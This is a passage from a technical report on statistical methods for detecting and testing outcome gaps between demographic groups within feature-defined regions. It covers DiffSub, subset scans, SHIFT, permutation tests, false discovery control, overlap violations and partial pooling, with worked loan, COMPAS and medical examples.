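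They also scanned data on 6,172 Florida defendants with risk scores from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. When defendants were grouped by age, the scan found a significant difference in rearrest among men with five or fewer prior offences. Police rearrested 35% of those aged 25 or over within two years, compared with 59% of those under 25. These rates are unadjusted, but the scan compared each older man's outcome with the rate expected for a younger man with the same features and a similar risk score. When defendants were grouped by race, the scan found no significant difference in rearrest for Black defendants with similar risk scores. This doesn't rule out an outcome shift, because the scan held the risk score fixed. Rearrest is also an imperfect record of reoffending, since police arrest some people more readily than others.

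### DiffSub

Xu and Vreeken's algorithm, DiffSub, learns a rule with an interval for each feature it uses, such as ages 45 to 55. It doesn't need bins. Gradient descent, which improves a rule through many small adjustments, doesn't work well with sharp intervals because a small change to an endpoint often changes nobody's membership. DiffSub therefore gives everyone a degree of membership between 0 and 1. For an interval from a to b, it is

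1 / (1 + e^(−(x − a)/t) + e^(−(b − x)/t))

The temperature t controls how blurred the interval is. For an interval from 0.3 to 0.7, a person at 0.5 has a membership of 0.58 when t = 0.2 and 0.96 when t = 0.05. For a person just outside the interval, at 0.25, the same change in t lowers membership from 0.42 to 0.27. DiffSub lowers t during training so that the endpoints are sharp by the end.

To combine features, DiffSub takes a weighted harmonic mean of their memberships, which is low if any one of them is low. With equal weights, memberships of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18. A feature with a weight of zero drops out of the rule. Gradient descent adjusts the endpoints and the weights to increase

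generality × divergence − λ × covariate dependence

The first two terms reward regions that contain a good share of both groups and have different outcome distributions in the two groups. The last term penalises regions where the outcome still varies with the features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty guards against false gaps like the one among borrowers with long tenure. For a yes-or-no outcome, DiffSub uses a random forest to predict the outcome for each set of features, separately for each group. It then measures how far each prediction is from the group's average in the region, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(y) log[P(y)/Q(y)], where P is the prediction and Q is the average.

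| Long tenure | Low income: repayment | High income: repayment | Group average | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.70 (200 people) | 0.90 (400 people) | 0.833 | 0.030 |
| Group B | 0.70 (300 people) | 0.90 (100 people) | 0.75 | 0.023 |

The covariate dependence is 0.030 + 0.023 = 0.053. Multiplying the region's divergence of 0.0053 by its generality of 0.87 (with γ = 0.2) gives a reward of 0.0046. Subtracting half the covariate dependence (λ = 0.5) gives a total of −0.022, so DiffSub rejects the region.

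For a continuous outcome such as a wage, DiffSub uses the squared difference between the predicted mean and the group's mean. This penalty depends on the units, so the analyst should standardise the outcome first. Measuring wages in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, for example, would make the penalty a million times larger.

### Testing DiffSub

Xu and Vreeken planted regions in simulated data on 2,000 people. Each region was defined by intervals on two features and contained 30% of the population. The gap between the groups was 1 outside the region and between 1.5 and 4 inside it. In one setting, the group attribute also shifted the average of each feature, as often happens with demographic groups. DiffSub recovered the region most accurately overall. One type of tree did well when group membership was random and another when it depended on the features, but both did poorly when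 the group attribute shifted the feature averages.

These tests were favourable to DiffSub, because the planted regions had exactly the shape it searches for and the outcome was otherwise a linear function of the features. The gap inside the region was also at least three times the standard deviation of the noise. The researchers tuned every method by how well it recovered regions they already knew, which nobody can do with real data.

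They also tested DiffSub on a standard benchmark for treatment effects, which combines real features with simulated outcomes. The table gives each method's error in estimating individual effects within the discovered region.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| X-learner | 1.19 |
| DiffSub | 1.73 |
| Causal forest | 2.17 |
| Honest causal tree | 2.33 |
| DiffSub without the penalty | 3.77 |

DiffSub estimates the effect in its region as the difference between the two groups' average outcomes. This simple estimate had a lower error than a causal forest, but the X-learner, which uses flexible models to estimate an effect for each person, was considerably more accurate. An analyst could use DiffSub to find a region and another method to measure the gap there.

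Removing the penalty more than doubled the error. But in the planted-region tests, DiffSub performed about as well with λ = 0 as with any value up to 0.5, and worse above that. So the penalty seems to matter more for estimating a gap correctly than for locating it, at least when the planted gap is large.

### Regions in medical data

DiffSub can look for the smallest difference instead of the largest. The heart-disease region from the earlier example is an exception to the general pattern because women and men there have similar rates of disease. To show that the rates there are nearly equal, an analyst would still need a confidence interval for the gap.

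In data on COVID-19 patients from two New York hospitals, Xu and Vreeken looked for the region where death rates differed most between men and women. The region they found consisted of non-Black patients with diabetes but without high blood pressure or cerebrovascular disease. Men in this region died at a much higher rate than women, though not at a high rate compared with all patients. An ordinary subgroup search, which compares a region with everyone else, found patients under 74 without coronary artery or cerebrovascular disease. Their death rate was low and differed little between men and women.

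Earlier studies had also found higher COVID-19 mortality among diabetic men than among diabetic women, which makes the result more plausible. Xu and Vreeken present the region as a hypothesis that needs further clinical investigation. The conditions on race and blood pressure need particular caution, because the search tried many combinations and the researchers didn't test whether the result could be due to chance.

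### Choosing between the methods

| | Residual method | Subset scan | DiffSub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the region | Depends on the second model | Allowed values for each feature | An interval for each feature used |
| Regions per run | One, possibly in several parts | One | One |
| Control of false positives | A shuffling check, used to choose the region's size | A p-value for the whole search | None |

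DiffSub's rules are usually the easiest to read, although its second COVID-19 region had seven conditions. The residual method gives a readable rule if the second model is a small tree, but not if it is a random forest. Scans can return odd combinations because they treat ordered values as unrelated categories. One scan of the COMPAS data found that women charged with misdemeanours reoffended less often than predicted if their risk score was 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. The list includes 6 but not 7 for no obvious reason, so noise probably influenced the rule.

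To find more than one region with DiffSub, an analyst can remove the people in the first region and run it again. With a scan, the analyst can instead adjust the expected probabilities for the first region and rescan everyone, so the new region can overlap with the first. The residual method can return separate areas in a single run, as it did for diabetes, but because the region's size is fixed, it may include people without a gap or leave out people with one.

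Only the scans provide a p-value that accounts for the whole search. The original bias scan simulates many datasets from the expected probabilities, scans each one, and counts how often the best score is at least as high as in the real data. This method treats the expected probabilities as exact, but if they come from group A, they are estimates. In the loan cell, group A's rate of 0.80 comes from 300 borrowers and has a standard error of about 0.023. If the estimate were 0.78, the score would fall from 20.9 to 16.3.

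The problem is much worse when the comparison group is tiny. One of Boxer and colleagues' scans comparing men with women returned a region of seven men and two women, all Native American and aged 25 or over. Police had rearrested one of the men and both women. The region scored 31.2, higher than a region with 246 women in another scan. Such a high score is possible only if the model fitted to women gave these men an average probability of rearrest above 99%.

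Boxer and colleagues allow for this kind of error by shuffling the group labels and repeating the whole procedure, including training the model for the comparison group. But shuffling also gives the two groups similar features, so the shuffled data may understate the errors that arise when a model trained on one group makes predictions for a group with very different features.

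## How can a real difference be told from sampling noise?

Unlike the true rates in the loan table, the repayment rates that a real lender observes vary by chance. In the high-income, short-tenure cell, which has 300 borrowers from group A and 200 from group B, the observed gap has a standard error of

√(0.80 × 0.20/300 + 0.60 × 0.40/200) = 0.042

The true gap of 0.20 is almost five standard errors from zero, so nearly every sample of this size would reveal it. With only 30 and 20 borrowers in the two groups, the standard error is 0.132. If the observed gap were still 0.20, its 95% interval would run from −0.06 to 0.46, and the lender couldn't rule out that the two groups repay equally well.

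### How many people a region needs

The *power* of a test is its probability of detecting a gap that exists. To detect repayment rates of 0.80 and 0.60 with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, a lender needs this many people from each group in the region:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.20² ≈ 79

This is enough for one region chosen in advance. If an analyst tests 1,000 regions and none has a gap, about 50 will still look significant. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a region needs a p-value below 0.00005 to count as significant. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less. In the formula, 4.06 replaces 1.96.

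| Repayment rates | People per group, one region tested | People per group, 1,000 regions tested |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 79 | 240 |
| 0.80 and 0.70 | 290 | 890 |
| 0.80 and 0.75 | 1,090 | 3,330 |

The number of people needed depends more on the size of the gap than on the number of tests. Detecting a gap a quarter as large takes about 14 times as many people, while testing 1,000 regions instead of one only triples the number of people needed. Even if the lender tested all 59,048 rules that can be made from ten two-level features, detecting the gap of 0.20 would take only about 330 people per group, but they would all have to be inside the region. A rule that fixes all ten features contains about one person in 1,024 on average, so the lender would need data on some 340,000 people from each group.

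### Why the best region looks too good

Suppose 1,000 separate regions each contain 30 borrowers from group A and 20 from group B, and everyone repays with probability 0.72. The true gap in each region is zero, and the observed gap has a standard error of 0.13. The largest of the 1,000 observed gaps will be about 0.42 on average, twice the real gap in the loan cell. An analyst who reported only that region, with an ordinary 95% interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.67, would seem to have strong evidence of a difference.

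With 300 and 200 borrowers in each region, the largest chance gap would average 0.13, so a real gap of 0.20 would usually stand out. The largest chance gap is also smaller when regions overlap, because overlapping regions share many people and their gaps tend to rise and fall together.

Selection exaggerates real gaps too. If the true gap is 0.20 and the region has 30 borrowers from one group and 20 from the other, a test detects the gap in only about a third of samples. The observed gap has to exceed about 0.26 to be significant, so every significant estimate is too high, and these estimates average about 0.34.

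### Holding out data

Athey and Imbens build "honest" trees by choosing regions on one half of the data and estimating the gaps on the other. The same split works with any search, because chance patterns in the first half don't carry over to the second. An analyst who selects one region from the first half therefore needs only one ordinary test on the second, however many regions the search covered.

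Splitting the data leaves less for the search, which may then choose the wrong region. Suppose that 1,000 separate regions each contain 158 people from each group, and that only one has a real gap, of 0.20. Each half then has 79 people per group in that region, enough for 80% power in the final test. But in the first half, the largest chance gap among the other 999 regions averages 0.23. The real region has the largest gap only about a third of the time, so the procedure succeeds about 27% of the time. Taking the ten regions with the largest first-half gaps to the final test, and correcting for ten tests, raises this to about 34%. Testing all 1,000 regions on the full data with a Bonferroni correction succeeds more often, about 47% of the time.

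Holding out data is more useful when nobody can list the regions in advance, as with a tree or DiffSub, which can place a boundary anywhere. It also keeps selection from inflating the estimated gap.

*Cross-fitting* wastes less data by swapping the halves and repeating the analysis. This works well for outcome models, since each person's outcome is compared with a prediction from a model fitted without it, and everyone contributes to the final estimate. It works less well for regions because the two searches may return different ones, and the average of their two gaps would then describe the search procedure rather than any particular group of borrowers.

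In their diabetes data, Lim and colleagues found that the region's score fell only slightly, from 0.103 on the training patients to 0.092 on the held-out patients. On the held-out patients, 100 random regions of the same size averaged 0.051 with a standard deviation of 0.007, so the difference is much too large to be chance. This shows that medical practices disagree more inside the region than elsewhere. The comparison wouldn't detect disagreement that was equally strong everywhere, because then no region would score higher than a random one.

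The held-out patients came from the same insurer as the others, so any quirk in how that insurer recorded treatments would appear in both sets. Lim and colleagues advise treating a discovered region as a hypothesis and testing it on an independent dataset.

### Shuffling the group labels

A *permutation test*, such as the one in Boxer and colleagues' scan, shuffles the group labels, repeats the whole search and records the best score. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffled datasets whose best score was at least as high as the real data's best score. Because every repetition includes the search, the p-value accounts for the number of regions tried.

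Lim and colleagues use shuffling to choose a region's size. For each candidate size, they compare the score on the real training data with the scores after shuffling the decision-makers, then choose the size with the smallest p-value. They tried eleven sizes, from 2% to 42% of the data, on 30 datasets with a planted region. The chosen sizes centred on the true one, 21%. The smallest of eleven p-values will fall below 0.05 by chance more than 5% of the time, so it isn't a valid test of whether the region is real.

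Shuffling demographic group labels breaks the link between group and features as well as the link between group and outcome. The test's null hypothesis is therefore that the groups match in both respects. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, warn that such a test may reject the null hypothesis only because the groups have different features. For example, the loan data without the outcome shift still have a raw gap of 0.10. Shuffling the labels of the 2,000 borrowers would produce gaps with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The p-value would be less than one in a million, even though covariate shift alone caused the gap.

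Shuffling can also give a wrong estimate of the amount of noise. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated two groups of 200 people and compared a classifier's error rates among those with a positive outcome, who made up 80% of one group and 20% of the other. The true error rate was 10% in both groups, but a permutation test at a nominal level of 5% rejected the hypothesis of equal error rates 12% of the time.

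The same arithmetic applies to repayment rates in a region with about 160 people from one group and 40 from the other. If both groups default at a rate of 10%, the observed gap has a standard error of 0.053. After shuffling, each group has about 100 people in the region and the standard error falls to 0.042, so ordinary gaps look unusually large. DiCiccio and colleagues fixed this by dividing every gap, real or shuffled, by its own estimated standard error, which lowered the false-positive rate to 4.9%.

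To deal with covariate shift, an analyst can shuffle labels only among people with similar features. In the loan data, this means shuffling within each of the four cells. Every shuffled dataset still has 400 group B borrowers with low income and short tenure, and the groups' features differ exactly as much as before.

The analyst has to divide continuous features such as income into bins. Suppose the repayment rate rises by 0.01 for each extra $1,000 of income, and group A's members earn $2,000 more on average than group B's within one bin. This income difference will create a false gap of 0.02 in repayment within that bin. Narrower bins reduce the false gap but contain fewer people to shuffle.

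*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) analyses this trade-off. Earlier theorists recommended about n^(2/5) bins, or roughly 21 for 2,000 people. Chen and colleagues allow much smaller bins, built by matching people on their features without looking at their groups or outcomes. They prove that the test loses only a limited amount of power even with bins of two people, provided that the distributions of group and outcome change smoothly with the features. A pair from the same group contributes nothing to the test, because swapping their labels has no effect. With many features, even the closest match may be a poor one.

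### Controlling the share of false discoveries

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive. An analyst listing regions to investigate may accept a few false positives, as long as most of the flagged regions have real differences. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of flagged regions that are false positives.

The standard way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. To limit the rate to 0.10, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × 0.10 divided by the number of regions, and flags the first k regions. Suppose four of ten regions have p-values of 0.002, 0.011, 0.019 and 0.034, and the other six have p-values above 0.2. The first four limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the procedure flags those four regions. A Bonferroni correction at 10%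 would flag only the first.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, applied the procedure to the COMPAS risk scores. They looked for groups of defendants, defined by race, sex and age, whose false-positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above average. The procedure flagged nearly every group aged under 25. To search for outcome shift instead, an analyst would compare each region's outcomes in one group with the outcomes that the other group's outcome function predicts.

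This adaptation weakens the guarantee. Cherian and Candès prove it for groups that don't overlap, and for overlapping groups when the quantity measured is yes-or-no, though they expect the procedure to work more widely. In both cases they assume a known target, but another group's outcome function is an estimate, and its errors can affect several regions at once. When there are too many possible regions to list, Cherian and Candès suggest testing the leaves of a tree fitted to separate data, as with an honest tree. This suits demographic comparisons because the leaves don't overlap.

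The false discovery rate applies to the whole list, not to each region on it. At a 10% rate, a list with 90 obvious gaps can also contain ten false ones, and these may include the surprising regions that attract the most attention. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that when no group has a real disparity, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of flagging anything.

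Another option is to calculate confidence bounds that hold for every region simultaneously. Cherian and Candès resample the data many times, find the largest error across all the regions in each resample, and use those errors to set the bounds. An analyst can then look at all the data, pick any region, and report its bound without holding out any data. Covering every region makes the intervals wider. For the 1,000 regions with 30 and 20 borrowers each, simultaneous 95% intervals would extend about 0.53 on either side of the estimate, compared with 0.25 for a single region.

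Simulations by Cherian and Candès show how much data such bounds need. The researchers generated predictions whose errors grew along one feature, then tried to certify every interval of that feature where the average squared error was below 0.5. Their improved method certified 15% of the qualifying intervals with 100 records and 74% with 1,600. The bounds were also slightly too optimistic. They were meant to all hold at once in 90% of trials, but did so in 81% to 89%, depending on the sample size.

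### The SHIFT test

SHIFT, a method by Singh and colleagues, tests whether a model's loss rises unacceptably between two populations, such as two hospitals, in any sufficiently large region. The analyst chooses the tolerance τ and the minimum region size in advance. For outcome shift, the null hypothesis is that no region above the minimum size has an average rise greater than τ. The method runs the test on held-out data and corrects for modelling errors.

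They suggest using two demographic groups as the populations to test for disparities in a model's performance. To compare the groups' outcomes, the outcome again replaces the loss, and the procedure has these steps:

1. On the first part of the data, estimate the outcome functions f and g of groups A and B.
2. Take as the candidate region everyone whose estimated gap, f(x) − g(x), exceeds τ.
3. On the second part, estimate the region's expected exceedance and test whether it is above zero.

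Step 3 needs a correction because the estimate of f is imperfect. A simple approach would compare the predictions from f with the actual outcomes of group B's members in the region. Suppose the estimated f gives a repayment probability of 0.76 in the high-income, short-tenure cell, where group A's true rate is 0.80. The gap would then appear to be 0.16. But held-out members of group A in the same cell repay at a rate 0.04 higher than predicted, and adding this difference to the gap gives 0.20.

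In a region with several cells, the correction weights group A's members so that their features match group B's. These weights are estimates too. If they were all 10% too large, the correction would be 0.044 instead of 0.040, leaving an error of 0.004. In general, the remaining error depends on the product of the errors in the outcome model and the weights, so it can be small even if neither is very accurate. When Singh and colleagues simulated two populations that differed only in their features, the uncorrected test falsely detected an outcome shift, while the corrected test controlled its false-positive rate.

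SHIFT and two kernel tests were compared on simulated datasets with an outcome shift planted in a region containing 7.8% of the data. Each dataset had ten features and 2,000 records from each population. SHIFT detected the shift in 56% of the datasets. One kernel test, which looks for any difference between the populations by comparing records that are similar across all the features, detected it in 26%, and the other in 6%. These rates are quite uncertain because there were few simulations, with 95% intervals of 42% to 70% for SHIFT and 16% to 40% for the better kernel test.

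SHIFT used 20% of the records to find the region and 80% to test it. That left about 31 records from each population inside the planted region for the search and about 125 for the final test. Although SHIFT was designed for this problem, it succeeded only slightly more than half the time. Singh and colleagues recommend a minimum region size of at least 100 records, which is close to the 79 per group needed to detect the gap in the loan cell.

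The test was better at detecting that a shift existed than at finding its boundaries. Singh and colleagues report that it recovered the shifted region with 74% accuracy. If accuracy here means the share of records classified correctly, a rule that placed no one in the region would have scored 92%.

Replacing loss with the outcome would also make this shift harder to find. The planted region had two ends, one with high values of a feature and one with low values. In the second population, the outcome became less common at the high end and more common at the low end. The model's predictions got worse at both ends, so the rises in loss added up. An analyst testing outcomes would have to test each direction separately and correct for running two tests. Each end also holds only about 4% of the data, below the 5% minimum size used in the simulation.

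If SHIFT rejects the null hypothesis, the average gap in the candidate region exceeds the tolerance, but some people in that region may have no gap. If it doesn't reject, the reason may be that the search picked a poor candidate. Singh and colleagues accept this loss of power because testing a single candidate requires fewer assumptions than testing every possible region.

### Why every test needs an assumption

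Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that when the features are continuous, no test can be both valid and powerful without some assumption about the population. Suppose a test has a false-positive rate of at most 5% for every population in which the outcome is independent of the group at each value of the features. Then its chance of detecting any given outcome shift is also at most 5%, however large the sample, which is no better than reporting a difference at random 5% of the time.

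The proof works by hiding one variable inside another. Suppose the hidden variable is the outcome, and take the borrowers with high income and short tenure. Suppose also that income is continuous, with endless decimal places. Now imagine a second population in which one distant decimal digit of each person's income is set to 1 if they repay and 0 if they default, which changes each income by less than a billionth of a cent.

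In the second population, income determines repayment exactly, so people with the same income have the same outcome regardless of group, and there is no outcome shift. The original difference is now covariate shift, because the digit is 1 for 80% of group A and 60% of group B. The two populations produce almost identical data, so a test must reject about equally often in both. A valid test can reject at most 5% of the time in the second population, so it can reject at most about 5% of the time in the first.

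In the full proof, Shah and Peters add a little noise after the hidden digit so that income remains continuous. A test's result might change with tiny changes in the data, so they consider many possible places to hide the variable and show that at least one of them works. Requiring overlap doesn't prevent the variable from being hidden this way, because both groups include people with each value of the digit.

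Shah and Peters assume that each person's group is random, but a lender might instead sample exactly 1,000 people from each group. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) proves the same result for groups of fixed size.

The result doesn't apply when the features have only a few distinct values, as in the loan table. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out this distinction. With four cells, an analyst can compare the groups within each cell and combine the results without assuming anything about how repayment changes from one cell to the next. Incomes in whole dollars also have distinct values, but if hardly any two borrowers have identical records, the analyst has to compare similar borrowers and assume something about how much small differences matter.

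It is reasonable to assume that a distant decimal of income doesn't determine repayment, but this assumption comes from knowledge of lending, and the data can't confirm it. More realistic violations can also cause errors. Suppose borrowers below a certain income get a subsidy that makes repayment much more likely, and one bin includes people on both sides of the cut-off. If a larger share of group B than of group A in that bin falls below the cut-off, shuffling within the bin can lead to a false finding of an outcome shift. An analyst who knew about the subsidy would put a bin boundary at the cut-off.

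Different tests rely on different assumptions. Shuffling within bins requires the distributions to be nearly constant inside each bin. One approach from Lee and colleagues requires an accurate estimate of how much more common each combination of features is in one group than in the other. Shah and Peters recommend choosing a test whose assumptions the analyst can judge, and they propose one that depends on two ordinary prediction models. One model predicts the outcome from the features, and the other predicts the group from the features. The test multiplies each person's two residuals and checks whether the average product, which estimates the expected conditional covariance, is zero.

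This test is valid only if the product of the two models' mean squared errors is much smaller than 1/n. With 2,000 borrowers, 1/n is 0.0005. If both models' estimates of the true probabilities are typically wrong by 0.05, the product is about 0.000006, so the models can be fairly rough. Like the expected conditional covariance, the test can miss gaps of opposite sign.

The test also needs no correction for searching, because it covers the whole population at once. Over all 2,000 borrowers in the loan data, the average product is 0.012, about 2.7 standard errors from zero, so the test would detect the outcome shift in almost four samples out of five. Most of those borrowers are in cells without a gap and only add noise. The same test within the high-income, short-tenure cell would give about 4.8 standard errors, but an analyst who had used the same borrowers to find that cell would have to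 correct for the search.

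## What can be learned where one group is scarce?

Suppose group B had only 3 borrowers with high income and short tenure instead of 200, with the rest of the loan data unchanged. Their true repayment rate is still 0.60, but with three borrowers the observed rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. In about 22% of samples all three repay, and group B appears to do better than group A. If two of the three repay, a 95% interval for group B's rate runs from 0.09 to 0.99.

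Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, distinguish two ways overlap can fail. In a *structural* violation, one group never occurs at certain feature values, as with men and a history of pregnancy. The conditional gap is then undefined, and more data wouldn't help. In a *practical* violation, both groups can occur, but the sample has few or no members of one group. The gap is defined, but estimates of it are very unstable.

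A fitted model will produce a prediction in either case. For example, a lender might model group B's repayment rate as an income effect plus a tenure effect. Among group B's long-tenure borrowers, the rate is 0.70 at low income and 0.90 at high income, so the model adds about 0.20 to the 0.60 rate for borrowers with low income and short tenure. It predicts about 0.79 for the scarce cell, borrowers with high income and short tenure, and the gap with group A almost disappears. With the original 200 borrowers, the same model would have predicted 0.65.

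Now suppose the lender uses a small tree that splits borrowers by tenure, then splits only the long-tenure borrowers by income. The tree predicts 0.60 for the scarce cell, a gap of 0.20. Both models match the repayment rates of group B's other 800 borrowers almost exactly, so the size of the gap depends on the choice of model. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) shows that assumptions weaker than linearity can sometimes justify such extrapolation, but some assumption is always necessary.

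Search algorithms can also favor cells where one group is scarce. Xu and Vreeken require only one member of each group in a region, and their generality weight falls slowly at the settings that worked well in their simulations. With γ = 0.2, the weight for this cell drops from 0.75 to 0.51 when group B shrinks from 200 borrowers to 3. If all three default, which happens 6% of the time, the cell scores 0.21, about twelve times its score in the full data.

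### Restricting the comparison

Economists who study wage gaps often find women whose combination of job, education and experience no man in the data shares. Ñopo (2004), in *Matching as a Tool to Decompose Wage Gaps*, compares only women and men with the same recorded characteristics, and divides the raw gap into four parts. Two are the usual parts for features and the outcome function, calculated only where both groups occur. The other two measure how much each group's unmatched members change that group's average. For group B, this is

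(share of group B unmatched) × (mean outcome of the unmatched − mean outcome of the matched)

Suppose the original loan data had no group A borrowers with low income and short tenure. The raw gap would be 0.162. The 400 group B borrowers in that cell would have no match. They repay at 0.60, compared with 0.70 for the rest of group B, and make up 40% of the group, so they lower its average by 0.04 and add that much to the gap. Among matched borrowers, features account for 0.056 of the gap and the outcome function for 0.067 (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). The outcome function accounted for 0.04 in the original data. Its share is larger here because the average covers 600 group B borrowers instead of 1,000, while the gap among high earners with short tenure is unchanged.

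In data from Peru for 1986 to 2000, Ñopo found no comparable person of the other sex for 30% of working women and 23% of working men. These unmatched workers accounted for 11 percentage points of the 45% wage gap. Differences in features accounted for another 6 points, and 28 remained unexplained.

The share of unmatched people can grow very large as an analyst adds features. Strittmatter and Wunsch (2021) studied records of 1.7 million Swiss employees in *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data*. When they matched women with men on the ten characteristics that best predicted men's wages, 55% of women in the private sector and 32% in the public sector had no comparable man. When they matched on every recorded characteristic, those shares rose to 89% and 70%.

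In the private sector, the unexplained gap fell from 13.4% under the loosest matching to 4.2% under the strictest. Part of this fall could reflect fairer comparisons, since stricter matching adjusts for more characteristics. But stricter matching also drops women who have no comparable men, and they might have had larger gaps than the women who remained. Nobody can check this, because the gap can't be estimated without comparable men. Strittmatter and Wunsch recommend requiring matches only on the most important characteristics and adjusting for the rest with a statistical model.

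Restriction is riskier when searching for regions than when estimating an average. If the last three group B borrowers left the scarce cell, matching would drop group A's 300 borrowers there and correctly find no gap in any remaining cell. The lender would learn nothing about how a new group B applicant with high income and short tenure would repay.

*Trimming* drops feature values where either group's share falls below a cut-off, such as 5%. Group B's share of the scarce cell is 1%, so trimming removes the cell even though it contains three people from group B. Overlap weights, such as those behind the shared distribution, reduce a cell's influence gradually as either group's share falls. They cut the scarce cell's share of the total weight from 30% to about 1%, and the average gap falls from 0.06 to 0.002. Both methods give stable answers, but about a population that can be hard to describe.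 Susmann and colleagues point out that with many features, working out who is left after trimming is a research problem.

### Bounds

Susmann and colleagues keep everyone in the comparison and report a range instead of a single number. They estimate the average effect of a treatment where overlap is good and assume the worst and best possible outcomes elsewhere. Their method needs an outcome with known limits, such as a repayment rate, which must lie between 0 and 1.

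In the scarce cell, group A's rate is 0.80 and group B's could be anything from 0 to 1, so the gap is between −0.20 and 0.80. The cell holds 303 of the 1,803 borrowers, or 16.8%, and the gap is zero in every other cell. The average gap over all borrowers is therefore between −0.034 and 0.134. Before allowing for sampling error, the width of this range equals the cell's share of borrowers.

These bounds can't rule out an average gap of zero. If group A also repaid at a rate 0.05 higher in each of the other cells, the range would be 0.008 to 0.176, and the lender could conclude that group A repays better on average. But the lender would still know almost nothing about the scarce cell.

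The bounds mean something different when applied to demographic groups. A patient who could never have received a drug still has a hypothetical outcome with it, which the original method bounds. But where a group has no members, there is no repayment rate to bound, so the adapted method makes most sense for practical violations, where members of the group exist but the sample has too few of them.

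### Partial pooling

*Partial pooling* pulls the estimate for each cell towards the average of all cells, and pulls small cells the most. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, explain how health researchers use it to estimate average outcomes in many small social groups. Applied to conditional gaps instead, the formula is

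pooled gap = R × (cell's own gap) + (1 − R) × (average gap), where R = V/(V + S)

V is the variance of the true gaps between cells, and S is the sampling variance of this cell's estimate.

Suppose a lender has many cells whose true gaps average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so V = 0.0025. One cell has 300 borrowers from group A, who repay at a rate of 0.80, and 3 from group B, who repay at a rate of 0.60. For that cell, S is 0.0805 and R = V/(V + S) = 0.0025/0.083 = 0.03, so 97% of the weight in the pooled estimate comes from the other cells.

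The table compares this real gap with the gap that chance alone typically produces (one standard deviation) in a cell of the same size where both groups repay at a rate of 0.80.

| Group B borrowers in the cell | R | Real gap of 0.20 after pooling | Typical chance gap before pooling | Typical chance gap after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.23 | 0.007 |
| 30 | 0.23 | 0.045 | 0.077 | 0.017 |
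| 200 | 0.59 | 0.118 | 0.037 | 0.022 |

With three borrowers, pooling removes nearly all of the chance gap and nearly all of the real one. It multiplies both by the same number, so it can't distinguish them in cells of equal size. Its main benefit is to keep small cells from filling the top of a ranking. *Intersectionality and benefit receipt* uses partial pooling for a similar reason, since traditional models risk more false positives in small groups.

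The smallest cells often belong to the same minority. Evans and colleagues warn that the model then gives more conservative estimates for that minority than for everyone else. A pooled gap near zero may reflect only the group's small sample, a limitation that *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy* also notes.

Evans and colleagues describe another version, which pulls each estimate towards the sum of separate effects, such as one for sex and one for income, instead of towards the overall average. In the loan data, this would pull group B's rate in the scarce cell towards 0.80, as the model with separate income and tenure effects did.

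The analyst can set the amount of pooling directly or use the data to choose it. *MESD* (2026), which compares how stable a model's explanations are across groups, uses the weight n/(n + λ), where n is the number of people in the group. With λ = 20, a group of three borrowers would get a weight of 0.13. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, instead choose the amount of pooling that best predicts held-out data, and let groups that share an attribute, such as age, inform each other's estimates.

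They measured a model's performance, but the same method can be used to estimate average outcomes. For groups of 25 or fewer people, their estimates were much more accurate than estimates made separately for each group. The confidence intervals improved less. They were at most 20% narrower, about the same improvement as adding 3 people to a group of 6.

### Comparisons with more than two groups

The residual method of Lim and colleagues needs at least two decision-makers for each kind of case, but each decision-maker doesn't have to see every kind. In their example, two judges handle only felonies and two others handle only misdemeanours. The method can compare the judges within each pair, although nobody can compare a felony judge with a misdemeanour judge.

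With two groups, "more than one" means both, so the requirement is the same as ordinary overlap. Scarcity also lowers the method's score. In the cell with three group B borrowers, the covariance between outcome and group is 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, compared with 0.048 in the original data, so a search would probably miss the cell.

If group A and a third group, C, both occur in a cell where group B is absent, the method can find a difference between A and C there, but it still can't reveal anything about B.

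### Intersecting attributes

Combining attributes such as race, sex and age multiplies the number of groups. If group B's original 200 borrowers in the high-income, short-tenure cell split evenly across two sexes and four age bands, each subgroup would have 25 people, fewer than the 79 needed to detect the gap of 0.20.

Demographic groups in real data are rarely the same size. Herlihy and colleagues sampled 5,000 hospital admissions of diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 were of women, 620 of women aged 80 or over, and only 6 of Hispanic women in that age band. Eight of the 32 combinations of race, sex and age had fewer than ten records, before any division by clinical features.

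Evans and colleagues simulated a dataset of 33,000 people in 384 combinations of sex, race, education, income and age, with group sizes based loosely on a US survey. The combinations average 86 people each, but 37 have fewer than ten. Education and income count as features in this report, so these combinations are more like the cells of the loan table, divided by group.

### Broad categories

Herlihy and colleagues note that analysts often leave out very small groups or merge them into a category such as "other". Merging increases the sample size but can hide differences between the merged groups. Suppose group B's 200 borrowers in the high-income, short-tenure cell consist of 150 from one population, who repay at 0.70, and 50 from another, who repay at 0.30. Their combined rate of 0.60 is 0.20 below group A's, but the true gap is 0.10 for the first population and 0.50 for the second.

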